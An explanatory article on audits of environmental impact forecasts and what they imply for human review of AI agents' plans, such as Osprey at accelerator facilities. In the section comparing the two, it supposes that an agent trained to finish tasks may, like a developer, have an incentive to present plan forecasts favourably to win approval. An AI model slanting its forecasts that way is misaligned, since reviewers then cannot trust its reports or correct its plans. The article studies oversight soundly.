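# How accurate are consequence forecasts submitted for approval, and what that means for AI plan review

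## What is a consequence forecast submitted for approval?

A consequence forecast is a statement, made before a decision, of what a proposed action will cause. Anyone who wants permission to build a dam, open a mine or lay a railway usually has to submit one, and officials base their decision partly on it. The most thoroughly studied forecasts come from environmental impact assessment (EIA), the procedure for predicting and weighing a project's environmental effects before officials decide whether to approve it. More than 180 countries use EIA in some form, and since the 1970s researchers have compared its forecasts with what happened, in studies called audits. Similarly, some AI systems now draw up a plan, describe its expected results and wait for a person to approve it. Whether the findings about EIA apply to AI plans depends on how similar the two processes are, particularly in what the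 proposer has to write down.

A document submitted for approval usually contains more than a forecast. Suppose a city wants to build a new sewage works on the coast. The goal is to treat the city's waste, and the plan sets the size of the works and where its pipe will discharge. The city also promises to disinfect the outflow with ultraviolet lamps. This is a mitigation, a measure promised in the plan to prevent or reduce a harm. The forecast, the only part that describes conditions once the works is running, is that bacteria at the nearest beach will stay below a stated count in summer.

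In practice the items overlap. "The project will protect bathing water" sounds like a forecast, but it restates the goal. The forecast also depends on the mitigation, since the bacteria count assumes that the lamps work. If the beach has to close in the first August, the engineers may have modelled the currents badly, or nobody may have switched on the lamps, and an auditor needs to know which. The auditor's work is easier if the forecast was a testable prediction, meaning one precise enough that a measurement could show it to be wrong. A predicted bacteria count is testable, but "no significant effect on water quality" is not testable until someone states what would count as significant.

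### The steps of an environmental impact assessment

*Principles of Environmental Impact Assessment Best Practice*, issued in 1999 by the International Association for Impact Assessment, the field's professional body, sets out the usual steps. The first is screening, which settles whether a proposal needs an EIA and in how much detail. A new sewage works probably needs one, but a replacement pump does not. Scoping then identifies the effects that are likely to matter and sets the terms of reference for the study. For the sewage works, the scope might include bathing water, shellfish and smell, but leave out lorry traffic. Scoping is important because nobody will forecast an effect it has dropped. The team also has to examine alternatives, such as another site for the pipe.

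Next, field workers carry out a baseline study, measuring the current state of the bacteria, the currents and the shellfish beds, ideally over several seasons. This is not a separate step in the IAIA list, but prediction and any later audit depend on it. Without a measurement from before the project, a bad reading afterwards could reflect a problem that already existed.

The prediction step, which IAIA calls impact analysis, can rest on a computer model of the discharge, experience with similar works or an expert's judgement. The team then proposes mitigation and judges the importance of the harm that would remain, called the "residual" impact. So the forecast that matters most to the decision often already includes the expected effect of the mitigation.

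The team writes all this up in an impact statement, called an environmental impact statement (EIS) in the United States. Reviewers check whether the statement meets its terms of reference, assesses the proposal satisfactorily and contains the information the decision-maker needs. At this stage, there are no outcomes to check the statement against. The authority then rejects the project or approves it with conditions. The last step is follow-up, which means monitoring the project after approval and acting on the results. A later training handout, IAIA's *EIA 'best practice'* (2002), adds that the statement should note any important qualifications to its predictions, and that follow-up should look for unforeseen impacts and for mitigation that does not work as intended.

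### Who writes the statement, and what US law asks of it

In much of the world, the proposer writes the statement and pays for it. Under European Union law, for example, the developer prepares the report, normally by hiring consultants, and a public authority examines it.

The American arrangement looks different on paper because a federal agency is responsible for writing the forecast. President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969 on 1 January 1970, and the "detailed statement" it required came to be known as the environmental impact statement (EIS), as the Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* recounts. The text now in force, in the U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of national environmental policy* and the section after it, makes "the responsible official" of a federal agency the author. The agency may be proposing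 the project itself, such as a dam, or ruling on someone else's application. For example, a group of seven Utah counties proposed an 88-mile railway through the Uinta Basin, and the Surface Transportation Board, a federal regulator, assessed it. A state agency may prepare the statement for some projects funded by federal grants if a federal official guides the work and independently evaluates the result.

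In the US, an environmental impact statement can carry an agency's name but be drafted by people paid by an applicant who wants the project approved. Applicants commonly pay for the consultants who write the statement under the agency's direction, and since 2023 the law has also let a project's sponsor prepare it under agency supervision.

NEPA's basic requirement is disclosure. For every major federal action that significantly affects the environment, the agency must write a statement describing the reasonably foreseeable effects, the unavoidable harms and a reasonable range of alternatives, including the consequences of doing nothing. The statement must also cover the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of federal resources. The agency must consult other agencies with relevant expertise and make the statement public.

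The act does not tell the agency what to decide once the statement is complete. The Supreme Court made this clear in the Utah railway case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025). A lower court had thrown out both the statement and the approval because the board had not fully examined the railway's foreseeable impacts. According to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of NEPA Review*, the Supreme Court upheld the statement because the lower court had not given the board the deference that NEPA cases require, and because the act did not require the board to consider upstream and downstream projects separate in time and place from the railway. The Court started from the principle that NEPA prescribes a process and no particular result. E&E News' *Supreme Court sets tighter limits on NEPA reviews* quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh's description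 of the act in the 8–0 ruling as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". The opinion, which the law firm Rieders Travis reproduces, says an agency may weigh environmental consequences as it reasonably sees fit under the other laws that bind it.

An agency can therefore forecast serious damage, publish the forecast and still legally approve the project. This may give agencies less reason to understate damage, but the law does not reward accurate forecasts either. The U.S. Code requires agencies to use reliable data and ensure the integrity of their analysis, but the section that creates the EIS does not require them to measure the effects later.

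### AI plan review

In AI plan review, an AI system submits a plan and its expected effects, and may act only after approval. This has become common in AI agents, which are language models that can operate software or equipment. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a study of an agent for Excel spreadsheets, describes the usual form, Plan Mode, in which the agent asks clarifying questions, presents a plan, and starts editing only once the user has agreed. Plan Mode is meant to let the user catch a wrong assumption before it does harm.

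Osprey applies the idea to machinery that is expensive to disrupt. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built it and first used it in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a ring-shaped particle accelerator in California that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes the original design. A person types a request in ordinary English. A language model reduces the conversation to a defined task, selects the relevant tools, and writes a complete plan in which each step lists the earlier results it needs. With planning mode on, the software then stops so the operator can approve, edit or reject the plan before any tool runs. Osprey also has a step-by-step mode, in which the model decides on each action after seeing the result of the last one. Because this mode never produces a complete plan, the operator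 can approve only individual steps, as Osprey's *Orchestration Architecture* explains.

Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*, asked the system to find out how far the gaps in certain adjustable magnets had ranged over three days. It then had to move each magnet from its widest gap to its narrowest and back, stopping at 30 points to measure the height of the beam. The physicists wanted to see whether the beam behaved differently as the gaps widened again, and it did not. An expert would have needed several hours to write and debug the scripts, while the system needed a few minutes. The measurement took about an hour. The laboratory had configured Osprey so that an operator had to approve anything that changed a setting on the machine.

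An Osprey plan contains little forecasting of consequences. According to *Orchestrator Planning*, part of the software's documentation, each step has an objective, an expected output and a criterion of success. In the worked example, which fetches a weather report, the expected output is a label for weather data and the criterion is that the data arrive. There is no field for side effects or probabilities. The automatic checks confirm that the tools in the plan exist and that the steps connect, but not that the plan will work. When a step would change the machine, according to Osprey's *Human Approval*, the operator sees the channels affected, the new values, the purpose and a list of safety concerns. The sample concern reads "Direct hardware write", followed by the channel and the value. This only restates the action, so the operator has to forecast its effect.

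By May 2026, Hellert, Martino and colleagues had replaced their own planner with a general-purpose coding agent, and seven US accelerator facilities had deployed the system (*Status of Osprey*). An operator still approves, modifies or rejects each action that would affect the machine. Even after approval, the software blocks any command that is sent to an unlisted channel or falls outside its channel's limits. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that at one of the seven, the Advanced Photon Source in Illinois, most of the deployment can only read data, and the agent changes settings only within well-defined measurement procedures. These limits serve the same purpose as the mitigation promised in an impact statement, but they apply whether or not anyone has read the plan.

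### How close is the parallel?

In both cases, someone decides on a plan before its outcome is known, relying on a forecast from the party that proposed it. A developer has an obvious interest in approval. An AI system's interest is less obvious, since nobody pays it for an approval. But AI developers train agents to complete tasks, and an agent does not complete its task if the reviewer rejects its plan. That gives some reason to expect a similar incentive, though only evidence can show whether it affects the forecasts.

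The reviewers also lack different kinds of knowledge. An official reading an EIS has seldom studied the estuary as long as the consultants, who may have spent two years on it. An accelerator operator may well know the machine better than the model does; Hellert and colleagues point out that much of the relevant expertise exists only in the heads of a few specialists. But the operator has not seen the script that the model wrote a minute ago for a control system with more than 230,000 channels. The operator may also have requested the job, and so may want it to go ahead, whereas an impact statement normally goes to other agencies and the public, some of whom would be glad to see the project fail.

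Federal environmental impact statements and coding agents' plans differ most obviously in pace and number. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality found that the statements completed from 2010 to 2018 took four and a half years on average, and there were about 140 a year. A programmer working with a coding agent could approve a dozen plans in an afternoon, which leaves little time for each. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on plan approval for coding agents, cites a deployment in which engineers approved 82% of the plans that the system successfully generated, and notes that approval does not show how carefully anyone read them.

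Trying again is also usually easier, since a user can undo a bad spreadsheet edit in a way that nobody can undo a reservoir. But the consequences of a mistake depend on what the agent controls. At the Advanced Light Source, any interruption of the beam delays dozens of experiments by at least half an hour and sometimes several hours, and a wrong magnet setting can damage the hardware.

### Scoring a forecast

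Outcomes that arrive within the hour let a forecaster build up a track record that others can score. When forecasts are given as probabilities, the first thing to check is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

The usual overall measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each forecast, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Perfect foresight earns 0, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. Suppose the statement for the sewage works had contained three probabilities:

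| Forecast | Probability | What happened | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The beach meets the bathing standard in its first summer | 0.9 | It did | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Neighbours complain of the smell | 0.2 | They did not | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| The shellfish bed stays open | 0.7 | It closed | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |

The Brier score is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.49) / 3 = 0.18. An author who leaned the same way on all three but wrote 100%, 0% and 100% would have scored worse, at (0 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.33, because the one confident mistake adds more to the score than the two perfect answers take off.

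Because the score squares the error, forecasters also get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the shellfish bed has a 70% chance can expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 by saying so. Claiming 90% raises the expected penalty to 0.25, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30. This incentive only works on a forecaster who cares more about the score than about getting the permit.

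Three forecasts are far too few to judge calibration, since events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance will still fail to happen three times in ten. Calibration alone also doesn't make forecasts useful. If one sewage works in ten breaches its limits, a consultant who writes "10%" in every statement will be perfectly calibrated over the years, with a respectable Brier score of 0.09, but the forecasts won't help an official tell which works are more likely to breach.

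## How accurate were impact forecasts in the large audits?

In published audits, the accuracy of impact forecasts ranged from about 30% to 85%. Much of this spread comes from differences in how the auditors defined an accurate forecast and which forecasts they could check. In most audits, the auditors judged more than half of the forecasts they reached a verdict on to be right or roughly right. But they reached no verdict on a large share of the forecasts in the impact statements, and one team could check only 12% of the forecasts it found.

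### From a statement to a score

Two papers in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987) explain the method in detail. Clark, Bisset and Tomlinson describe an Aberdeen University audit of four British developments: the oil terminals at Sullom Voe in Shetland and Flotta in Orkney, the Redcar steelworks and the Cow Green reservoir. Paul Culhane reports on 29 US environmental impact statements, for projects ranging from a nuclear power station to a suburban housing estate.

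The auditor starts by listing the forecasts in a statement, which requires defining what counts as a forecast. The two teams chose different definitions. The Aberdeen team counted a passage only if it gave some probability that the project would change the environment or leave it unchanged. A figure for the pollutants in a factory's effluent did not qualify, because it describes the factory, but a figure for the pollutants in the river downstream did. The team also left out social and economic effects, the effects of mitigation measures, and passages that described a similar project elsewhere without claiming that the new one would have the same effects. Culhane counted any passage about the future consequences of the proposal, which gave 1,105 forecasts, including 180 about mitigation and 93 about the project's own objectives.

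Listing the forecasts takes judgement, even with a written definition. When one of Culhane's investigators recoded 288 of them, 11.5% of the codes differed from the first round.

Next, the auditor sets aside forecasts too vague to test. One British statement held that "the likelihood of objectionable odours reaching local inhabitants is small", which fits almost any number of complaints. The Aberdeen team discarded only 19 of its 791 forecasts for this reason, because it gave vague wording a definite meaning wherever it could, sometimes by asking the people who had written it. This kept many forecasts in the audit, but it also let the writers explain, after the effects were known, what they had meant.

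Many precise forecasts can't be tested either, because the project changed after the team wrote the statement. If a consultant calculates the pollution from a chimney of one height and the company builds one of a different height, the measurements don't test the calculation. At Redcar, 160 of the 220 forecasts were untestable because the company changed the design on which the air-pollution figures were based. Other forecasts apply only in certain conditions. The Flotta statement contained hundreds of forecasts of where spilled oil would drift in different winds, and an auditor can test one of these only if oil spills in the wind that forecast covers.

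To check the remaining forecasts, an auditor needs measurements from before and after the project, and a way to separate the project's effect from other changes. At Redcar, the statement forecast air pollution from the steelworks alone, while the monitoring stations measured pollution from every source in the area. Clark and colleagues recommend continuing to measure at a control site, beyond the project's reach, to show what would have happened without it. A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. In St Paul, Minnesota, the number of pupils at a school beside a new housing development had been falling for years and levelled off in the autumn of 1978. The first residents had not yet moved in, but the change could be mistaken for an effect of the housing.

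Measurements of this quality are expensive. A University of Wisconsin team collected them for one coal-fired power plant, the Columbia station, with scientists from several disciplines who started work before the plant was complete. Culhane wanted to cover many kinds of project at moderate cost, so he used existing agency records and 120 interviews. The Aberdeen team relied mostly on local experts. It asked them whether the conditions stated in the forecast had occurred and, if so, whether the effect had followed. When an expert gave an interpretation without monitoring results to support it, the team looked for a second opinion.

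The auditor also has to check whether the proposer carried out any mitigation that the forecast assumed. In 1974 the US Army Corps of Engineers proposed to blast rock from a shipping channel near Boston, close to petroleum tanks. It promised to monitor every blast so that the nearest building onshore would not vibrate at more than 0.5 inches per second. Over 36 days of blasting, only three readings exceeded 0.23, and the highest was 0.53. For comparison, the contractor measured 0.52 when a small child jumped on a carpeted floor in the same house. Culhane rated the forecast as close and the effect as less harmful than forecast, and recorded separately that the Corps had kept its promise to monitor. Culhane found that agencies generally kept such promises. Where mitigation was a side issue, the team recorded 15 measures as done and one as not done.

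The Aberdeen figures show how many forecasts each of these steps removes:

| | Sullom Voe | Flotta | Redcar | Cow Green | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts found | 52 | 459 | 220 | 60 | 791 |
| Wording too vague | 11 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| Project design changed | 0 | 6 | 160 | 18 | 184 |
| Stated conditions never arose | 6 | 395 | 0 | 6 | 407 |
| No data on the effect | 8 | 36 | 36 | 7 | 87 |
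| **Audited** | **27** | **17** | **21** | **29** | **94** |
| Accurate | 18 | 7 | 5 | 14 | 44 |
| Inaccurate | 9 | 5 | 6 | 13 | 33 |
| No firm verdict | 0 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 17 |

The team could audit 94 of 791 forecasts, or 12%. Half of the total were oil-spill forecasts for Flotta whose conditions never arose. The 87 forecasts that could not be audited for lack of data are more worrying. Some of the monitoring programmes were unrelated to the effects that the statements had identified as important. These were favourable cases, since the team had looked for projects with plenty of monitoring data. Even at Sullom Voe and Cow Green, which had the most intensive monitoring of the four, it could audit only about half of the forecasts.

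Of the 77 forecasts that received a verdict, 44 (57%) were accurate. Including the 17 without a verdict in the total lowers the figure to 47%.

Cow Green had no formal impact assessment. The team took most of its forecasts from transcripts of parliamentary committee hearings in the 1960s, where witnesses argued over whether to allow the reservoir. Of the 27 forecasts that received a verdict, 14 were accurate, compared with 30 out of 50 for the three projects with impact statements. Clark and colleagues concluded that the statements had performed no better than the hearings. With numbers this small, though, the comparison could easily miss a real improvement.

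### How strict is "accurate"?

Culhane's team originally planned to use a statistical test to compare the trend in each forecast with the trend in the measurements. Ideally, each statement would have given at least two values from before the project and two forecast values for afterwards. But only 21 of the 1,105 forecasts gave a series of values over time, and fewer than a quarter gave any number at all. Only one gave a numerical probability, so nobody could have calculated a Brier score for these statements or checked their calibration.

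The team fell back on judging cases one at a time. It looked for data on several kinds of effect in every statement and ended up with 239 effects, measured in 53 units. The team rated the data "exact" for 97 of the effects, "adequate" for 94 and "low adequate" for 48. It then gave each effect one of 20 codes for how well it matched the forecast.

In one of the straightforward cases, the Corps forecast that the water behind Paint Creek Dam in Ohio would separate into layers in warm months, with an upper layer 10 to 20 feet deep and no oxygen at the bottom. Regular measurements over the following years confirmed this, though the upper layer was usually closer to 10 feet deep than 20. The team coded the forecast as "close".

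The forecast for Newington Forest, a housing estate in Virginia next to a police firing range, was plainly wrong. The Department of Housing and Urban Development said in its 1977 statement that "there is no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983, military police hit several houses and gardens with a few dozen stray bullets.

The forecast for the Boston channel was another clear failure. The Corps deepened the channel to let in larger tankers, and the economic case depended on their arrival. Before the work, 30 to 50 ships of the deepest class came in each year. From 1978 to 1981, there were 15 to 25. The power station that had received most of those ships closed at about the time the Corps finished the channel. The engineers had deepened the channel as planned, but the forecast also depended on a customer they did not control.

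In other cases, the verdict depended on what the forecast's words meant. In 1975 the National Park Service proposed 115,807 acres of Grand Teton National Park as wilderness. It raised the area to 122,604 acres after a boundary survey, and has managed the land as wilderness ever since. But only Congress can create an official wilderness, and it never voted on this one. The team judged the forecast "complex, but basically accurate", though someone applying the legal definition of wilderness might well have disagreed.

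The St Paul housing development shows how vagueness can make a forecast hard to prove wrong. Its impact statement predicted that the local schools would have room for the children who moved in. The nearest school had about 300 pupils and had recently had almost 600, so anything from a fall in numbers to a doubling would have fitted the forecast. The team coded this effect as "within range of a vague forecast". It gave that code to 64 of the 239 effects and coded 65 as "close".

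The headline result depends on what one does with those 64. Culhane sorted the codes into four ranks, and the share of accurate forecasts changes with the rank at which one draws the line:

| What counts as accurate | Effects, out of 239 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the forecast, or arguably accurate in a complicated case | 69 | 29% |
| The above, plus effects that fit a vague forecast, were obvious in advance, had not happened yet, or were absent as forecast | 154 | 64% |
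| Everything except forecasts that the outcome contradicted and harmful effects that the statement missed or badly understated | 219 | 92% |

Culhane summarized the forecasts as "not inaccurate", a deliberate double negative. A forecast got the bottom rank only if the evidence clearly counted against it. That rule is reasonable for deciding whether to blame an agency, but it makes agencies look better at forecasting than they are, because vague forecasts are hard to prove wrong.

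There is a case for giving vague forecasts some credit. Peter Duinker, another contributor to the same conference, argued that a forecast is better quantitative and wrong than qualitative and untestable. Culhane disagreed, arguing that Congress passed NEPA to make agencies think about consequences and expose their plans to criticism, and that the remark about the St Paul schools sensibly served this purpose. An official deciding whether to build another school needs to know little more than "there is room". But Culhane conceded that a forecast with no usable number can't be used to calculate a project's net benefit, which the economic case for a dam or a channel requires. The 29% is the more informative figure as evidence of forecasting skill, because those forecasts could have turned out wrong.

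### Scoring the size of an effect

The Aberdeen and US audits checked whether forecasts were right. Ralf Buckley's *Auditing the Precision and Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions in Australia* (*Environmental Monitoring and Assessment*, 1991) measured how far off they were. Its main result was a mean accuracy of 44% for numerical forecasts that monitoring could test.

Buckley's 44% is an average of degrees of accuracy. It measures how close the forecast size of an effect came to the measured size, so the average could be 44% without a single forecast being exactly right. *Who's assessing the assessments*, a trade-press article in Canadian Consulting Engineer, reports that Buckley reviewed 181 impact statements and found the predictions less than 50% accurate, which could be misread as meaning that more than half the predictions were wrong.

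Accuracy can be thought of as the smaller of the forecast and actual figures divided by the larger. A forecast of 100 tonnes of dust would score 50% if the actual amount was 200 tonnes, as would a forecast of 200 tonnes if the actual amount was 100. A score of 44% means the forecast was off by a factor of about 2.3.

Buckley also found that mean accuracy was 33% where the effect was worse than forecast and 53% where it was not. Those scores correspond to errors of about threefold and a little under twofold. If the two groups make up all the tested forecasts, the overall mean of 44% implies that the effect was worse than forecast in about 45% of cases (0.45 × 33 + 0.55 × 53 = 44). So forecasts understated the harm about as often as they did not, but the errors were larger when they did. Audits of single kinds of effect, such as noise or traffic, give better evidence about direction.

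Scoring by ratio can reverse the verdict on a particular forecast. The Grand Teton acreage would score 94%, regardless of what Congress did. The blasting near Boston would score badly, because nearly all the readings were less than half of the 0.5 limit, and a reading of 0.23 scores only 46%. Yet the Corps had promised only to stay under that limit, and it did, except for one reading that was 0.03 over. A ratio is a fair measure of a forecast of what will happen, but not of a forecast of the worst that could happen. Many figures in impact statements are worst-case forecasts, since an engineer who wants to show that a project will meet a legal limit may well assume the worst conditions.

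For three case studies, *Post-development Auditing of EIA Predictive Techniques* compared the effects that a particular forecasting method had predicted at a site with the effects that monitoring found there, and analysed how the errors varied across the site. This is more useful for improving a model than a verdict of "inaccurate". If a noise model's predictions are accurate near a road but consistently too low behind a hill, its users know what to fix.

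### Scoring only whether an effect occurred

At the other extreme, Molefe ignored size altogether in *Effective Impact Prediction*, a master's dissertation at the University of the Witwatersrand. Molefe audited three large projects of Eskom, South Africa's main electricity company: the Kusile and Medupi coal-fired power stations and the Ingula pumped-storage scheme. All three were still being built, so Molefe considered only the effects of construction, and only those on the physical environment, plants and animals.

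The three reports forecast 47 such effects, and 40 of them occurred, which gives the 85% accuracy that Molefe reports. Another four effects occurred that the reports had not forecast, so the reports caught 40 of the 44 effects that occurred, or 91%. The first percentage falls when consultants forecast effects that never appear, and the second falls when they miss effects that do. A cautious consultant who lists everything imaginable will raise the second percentage but lower the first, and Molefe suspects that some of this happened. Counting both kinds of error, the reports were right about 40 of 51 effects, or 78%.

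These scores are high, but the test was easy. A forecast counted as accurate if the effect noticeably changed the site, even if the change was smaller than the report had suggested. Building a power station on farmland is almost certain to raise dust, remove vegetation and make noise. Molefe points out that most forecasts were of effects people commonly expect on large building sites.

The seven forecasts that "failed" are also a mixed group. One was that chemicals from Kusile would reach the rivers if workers spilled them, but the audit reports recorded no such spills. Another was that gypsum would contaminate the groundwater at Medupi, and Molefe credits protective measures with preventing this. A third concerned water for equipment at Medupi that was not yet running. Treating these as errors penalises a consultant for a warning that people heeded, or for an effect that was not yet due.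 The Aberdeen method would have excluded at least the first and the third.

The evidence came from people close to the projects. Molefe did not inspect the sites, and relied on reports by auditors whom Eskom had hired to check its compliance with permits, on aerial photographs, and on interviews with two environmental staff at each site. Compliance auditors look for breaches of permit conditions and don't compare effects with forecasts, so they may not have recorded an effect that broke no rule.

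Molefe also cites two earlier South African audits with lower results, 66% for a shopping mall in Potchefstroom and 69.6% for projects in the Free State and Northern Cape. Molefe concludes that Eskom's forecasts were better. They may have been, but the comparison is valid only if all three studies covered the same kinds of effect and used the same test.

### The forecasts that nobody could check

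*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (Wood, Dipper and Jones, 2000) is the largest of the British audits. Wood and his colleagues used site visits, interviews and documents to follow up 865 forecasts from 28 UK projects that had received planning permission. They could audit 488 of the forecasts, and classed 383 as accurate or nearly accurate and 105 as inaccurate. Later writers quote the accuracy rate as 79% (383 / 488 = 78.5%).

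It is a share of the auditable forecasts. The other 377, or 44% of the total, had no verdict, mainly because there were no data, because the wording was vague or ambiguous, or because of timing. To see how much this matters, suppose first that all 377 were wrong, and then that all of them were right:

- Lowest possible share: 383 / 865 = 44%
- Highest possible share: (383 + 377) / 865 = 88%

So the share of accurate forecasts in the audit could be anywhere from 44% to 88%. (This 44% is unrelated to Buckley's 44%.) If half of the unchecked forecasts were right, the overall share would be 66%. The same calculation for the Aberdeen audit gives a range of 6% to 96%, which is too wide to be of much use.

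The 79% holds across all 865 forecasts only if the unchecked ones were right about as often as the checked ones. Vague forecasts are hard to get wrong, so counting them might raise the share. Forecasts of distant effects are probably harder to get right than forecasts of immediate ones, so counting them might lower it. The effects nobody measures may also be the ones the developer understood least. Even a better audit couldn't determine whether the vaguest forecasts were right, because nobody ever settled what would have made them false.

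The 79% also depends on how much error "nearly accurate" allows. A generous margin would include forecasts that Culhane's team would have coded as "exceeds forecast" or "less than forecast", its second-lowest rank. There were 35 such forecasts, compared with 15 that the outcome flatly contradicted.

### Effects that nobody forecast

All these percentages are based on what the statement contained, and most leave out effects that it never mentioned. The auditors found few such effects. Wood and colleagues counted six across their 28 projects. Culhane's team found three, two of them minor and beneficial. The third was harmful and occurred at Tacoma Harbour in Washington State, where dredging stirred up toxic substances that researchers found in the sediment only after the statement was complete. In five more cases, the statement had understated the effect so badly that the team did not count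 it as foreseen. In one of these, the Corps had flatly denied an effect that the Environmental Protection Agency predicted in its comments on the draft, and the effect occurred.

Molefe found four unpredicted impacts at the Eskom sites, including silted storm drains and fly ash spills. The Aberdeen team found several, mostly away from the project, such as the effects of quarrying stone and gravel for construction. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, a note from EIANZ, the professional institute for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, similarly concludes from the few follow-up studies that assessors rarely miss an effect entirely but often overestimate or underestimate it.

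This is weaker evidence than it appears, because an auditor can find an effect missing from the statement only if someone noticed it. Culhane's team asked people who knew the projects, and they could not report a slow decline in an insect that nobody was counting. To reduce this problem, some auditors find out what effects a project has had before they read the forecasts. Molefe did this by adapting a procedure that Wilson published in 1998. It makes omissions easier to spot, but somebody must still have looked at the right part of the environment.

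### Why there is no overall average

The audits with a usable score are these:

| Audit | Projects | What the auditors scored | Meaning of the percentage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aberdeen (Clark and colleagues) | 4 in Britain | 94 of 791 forecasts | Share accurate, where there was a verdict | 57% |
| Culhane | 29 in the US | 239 effects | Share close or arguably accurate | 29% (64% with vague and similar cases) |
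| Buckley | Australian projects | Testable forecasts with a number | Average closeness in size | 44% |
| Wood and colleagues | 28 in the UK | 488 of 865 forecasts | Share accurate or nearly accurate | 79% |
| Molefe | 3 in South Africa | 47 forecast effects | Share that occurred at all | 85% |

Averaging the last column would give an accuracy rate of about 60%, but that number would be meaningless because the figures measure different things. Buckley's figure is a different kind of quantity from the rest, and the other audits used different tests from one another. Many of Culhane's 35 effects that were noticeably larger or smaller than forecast would count as successes if the test were whether the effect occurred at all, while some of Molefe's 40 successes might fail if judged by closeness in size.

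The audits also covered different subjects. Culhane included school enrolments and shipping, the Aberdeen team excluded everything social or economic, and Molefe covered effects only up to the end of construction. Bailey, Hobbs and Saunders's 1992 audit, *Environmental Auditing: Artificial Waterway Developments in Western Australia*, covered only one type of development. The results of two audits may therefore differ because of the countries, decades, projects or effects they covered, and there are too few audits to tell which of these is responsible.

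The audits also contain fewer independent tests than forecasts. If a consultant runs one air-pollution model and reports the result for 50 locations, an error in the model can make all 50 forecasts wrong. The audits cover hundreds of forecasts but only 4, 29, 28 and 3 projects (excluding Buckley), and the number of projects is a better guide to how much the results might change in a new sample.

Comparisons within one audit are safer, since the same people applied the same test throughout. In Culhane's sample, for example, promises of mitigation scored better than other forecasts, and forecasts on controversial subjects scored worst, with none of them simply "close". The public and other agencies are most likely to be arguing over the controversial forecasts when an official has to decide, so an average over all the forecasts in a statement may overstate how far the official can rely on the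 important ones.

### Only projects that went ahead

None of the audits covers a project that officials refused or a developer abandoned, because an auditor needs an outcome to compare with the forecast. Culhane began with a random sample of 150 statements filed between 1974 and 1978, but had to find out which projects had gone ahead before choosing the 29. Wood and colleagues chose projects with planning permission, and Molefe chose three that Eskom was already building.

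If a consultant forecasts that a marina will destroy a seagrass bed and the authority refuses permission, the marina is never built and no audit can check the forecast. It may have been accurate and useful, or the seagrass may have survived. Audits can therefore find some of the harm that officials unknowingly accepted, but they can't identify harmless projects that officials rejected.

The missing cases are unlikely to resemble the rest. Officials are more likely to approve a project if its forecast is favourable, and some forecasts are favourable because they are mistaken. This selection could make approved forecasts too optimistic on average even if every consultant was honest. The audits cannot measure this effect, because that would require building some of the projects that officials rejected.

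## Which effects were forecast worst, and in which direction?

In audits of single kinds of effect, the clearest failures were forecasts of water pollution from US metal mines, which were mostly too low, and of jobs and taxes from mines in British Columbia, which were mostly too high. Forecasts of the effects of offshore wind farms were also too high, because developers assessed far more construction than they carried out. For wind farms on land, the main problem was that assessors could not tell which sites would kill the most birds and bats. The direction of the errors and the step at which the forecasts failed are easier to see in these audits because each applies one approach to one kind of effect.

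### Water pollution from metal mines

Hardrock mines extract metals such as gold and copper from solid rock. Much of this rock contains sulphides, which form acid when they meet air and water. The acid dissolves other metals, and rain can carry the mixture into streams and groundwater, sometimes years after digging starts. Before a mine opens, consultants test rock samples and study how water moves through the site. Their impact statements can contain two forecasts of the pollution, one without mitigation and one that assumes mitigation works.

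Kuipers, Maest and colleagues (2006), in *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines*, checked both against later measurements at 25 US mines. Earthworks, a group that campaigns against destructive mining, funded the work, but the measurements came largely from state regulators and later impact statements. The team had read documents for 71 mines. From these it chose mines with accessible data, and tried to match the full group's range of climates, metals and methods. Regulators have more reason to test the water at a polluted mine, so choosing mines with accessible data may have exaggerated the failure rate.

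Mining caused pollution above water-quality standards at 19 of the 25 mines, or 76%. Two more mines exceeded the standards, possibly because of conditions that existed before mining.

| | Surface water | Groundwater |
|---|---|---|
| Mines where mining broke the standards | 15 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Of these, low impact forecast without mitigation | 4 of 15 | 2 of 13 |
| Of these, low impact forecast with mitigation | 11 of 15 | 10 of 13 |

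In most of these cases, the forecasters foresaw the danger but expected mitigation to remove it. At 11 of the 13 mines that polluted groundwater, they had rated the risk without mitigation as moderate or high. In *Predicted Versus Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mine Sites*, a conference paper from the same project, Maest, Kuipers and colleagues (2006) concluded that the forecasts made before allowing for mitigation were more accurate.

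Of the 18 mines forecast to stay within the standards for surface water, seven did and 11 did not. For groundwater, favourable forecasts were wrong at 10 of 15 mines. In each group, three of the correct favourable forecasts were for desert mines in California.

Nearly all the statements forecast water that would meet the standards because, as Maest and colleagues point out, a regulator generally can't approve a mine if its statement forecasts otherwise. Such a forecast can be wrong only if the water turns out worse, so the errors could hardly have gone the other way. Kuipers and colleagues credit just one mine, McLaughlin in California, with correctly forecasting problems even with mitigation in place. Even there, acid formed although it had been forecast as unlikely.

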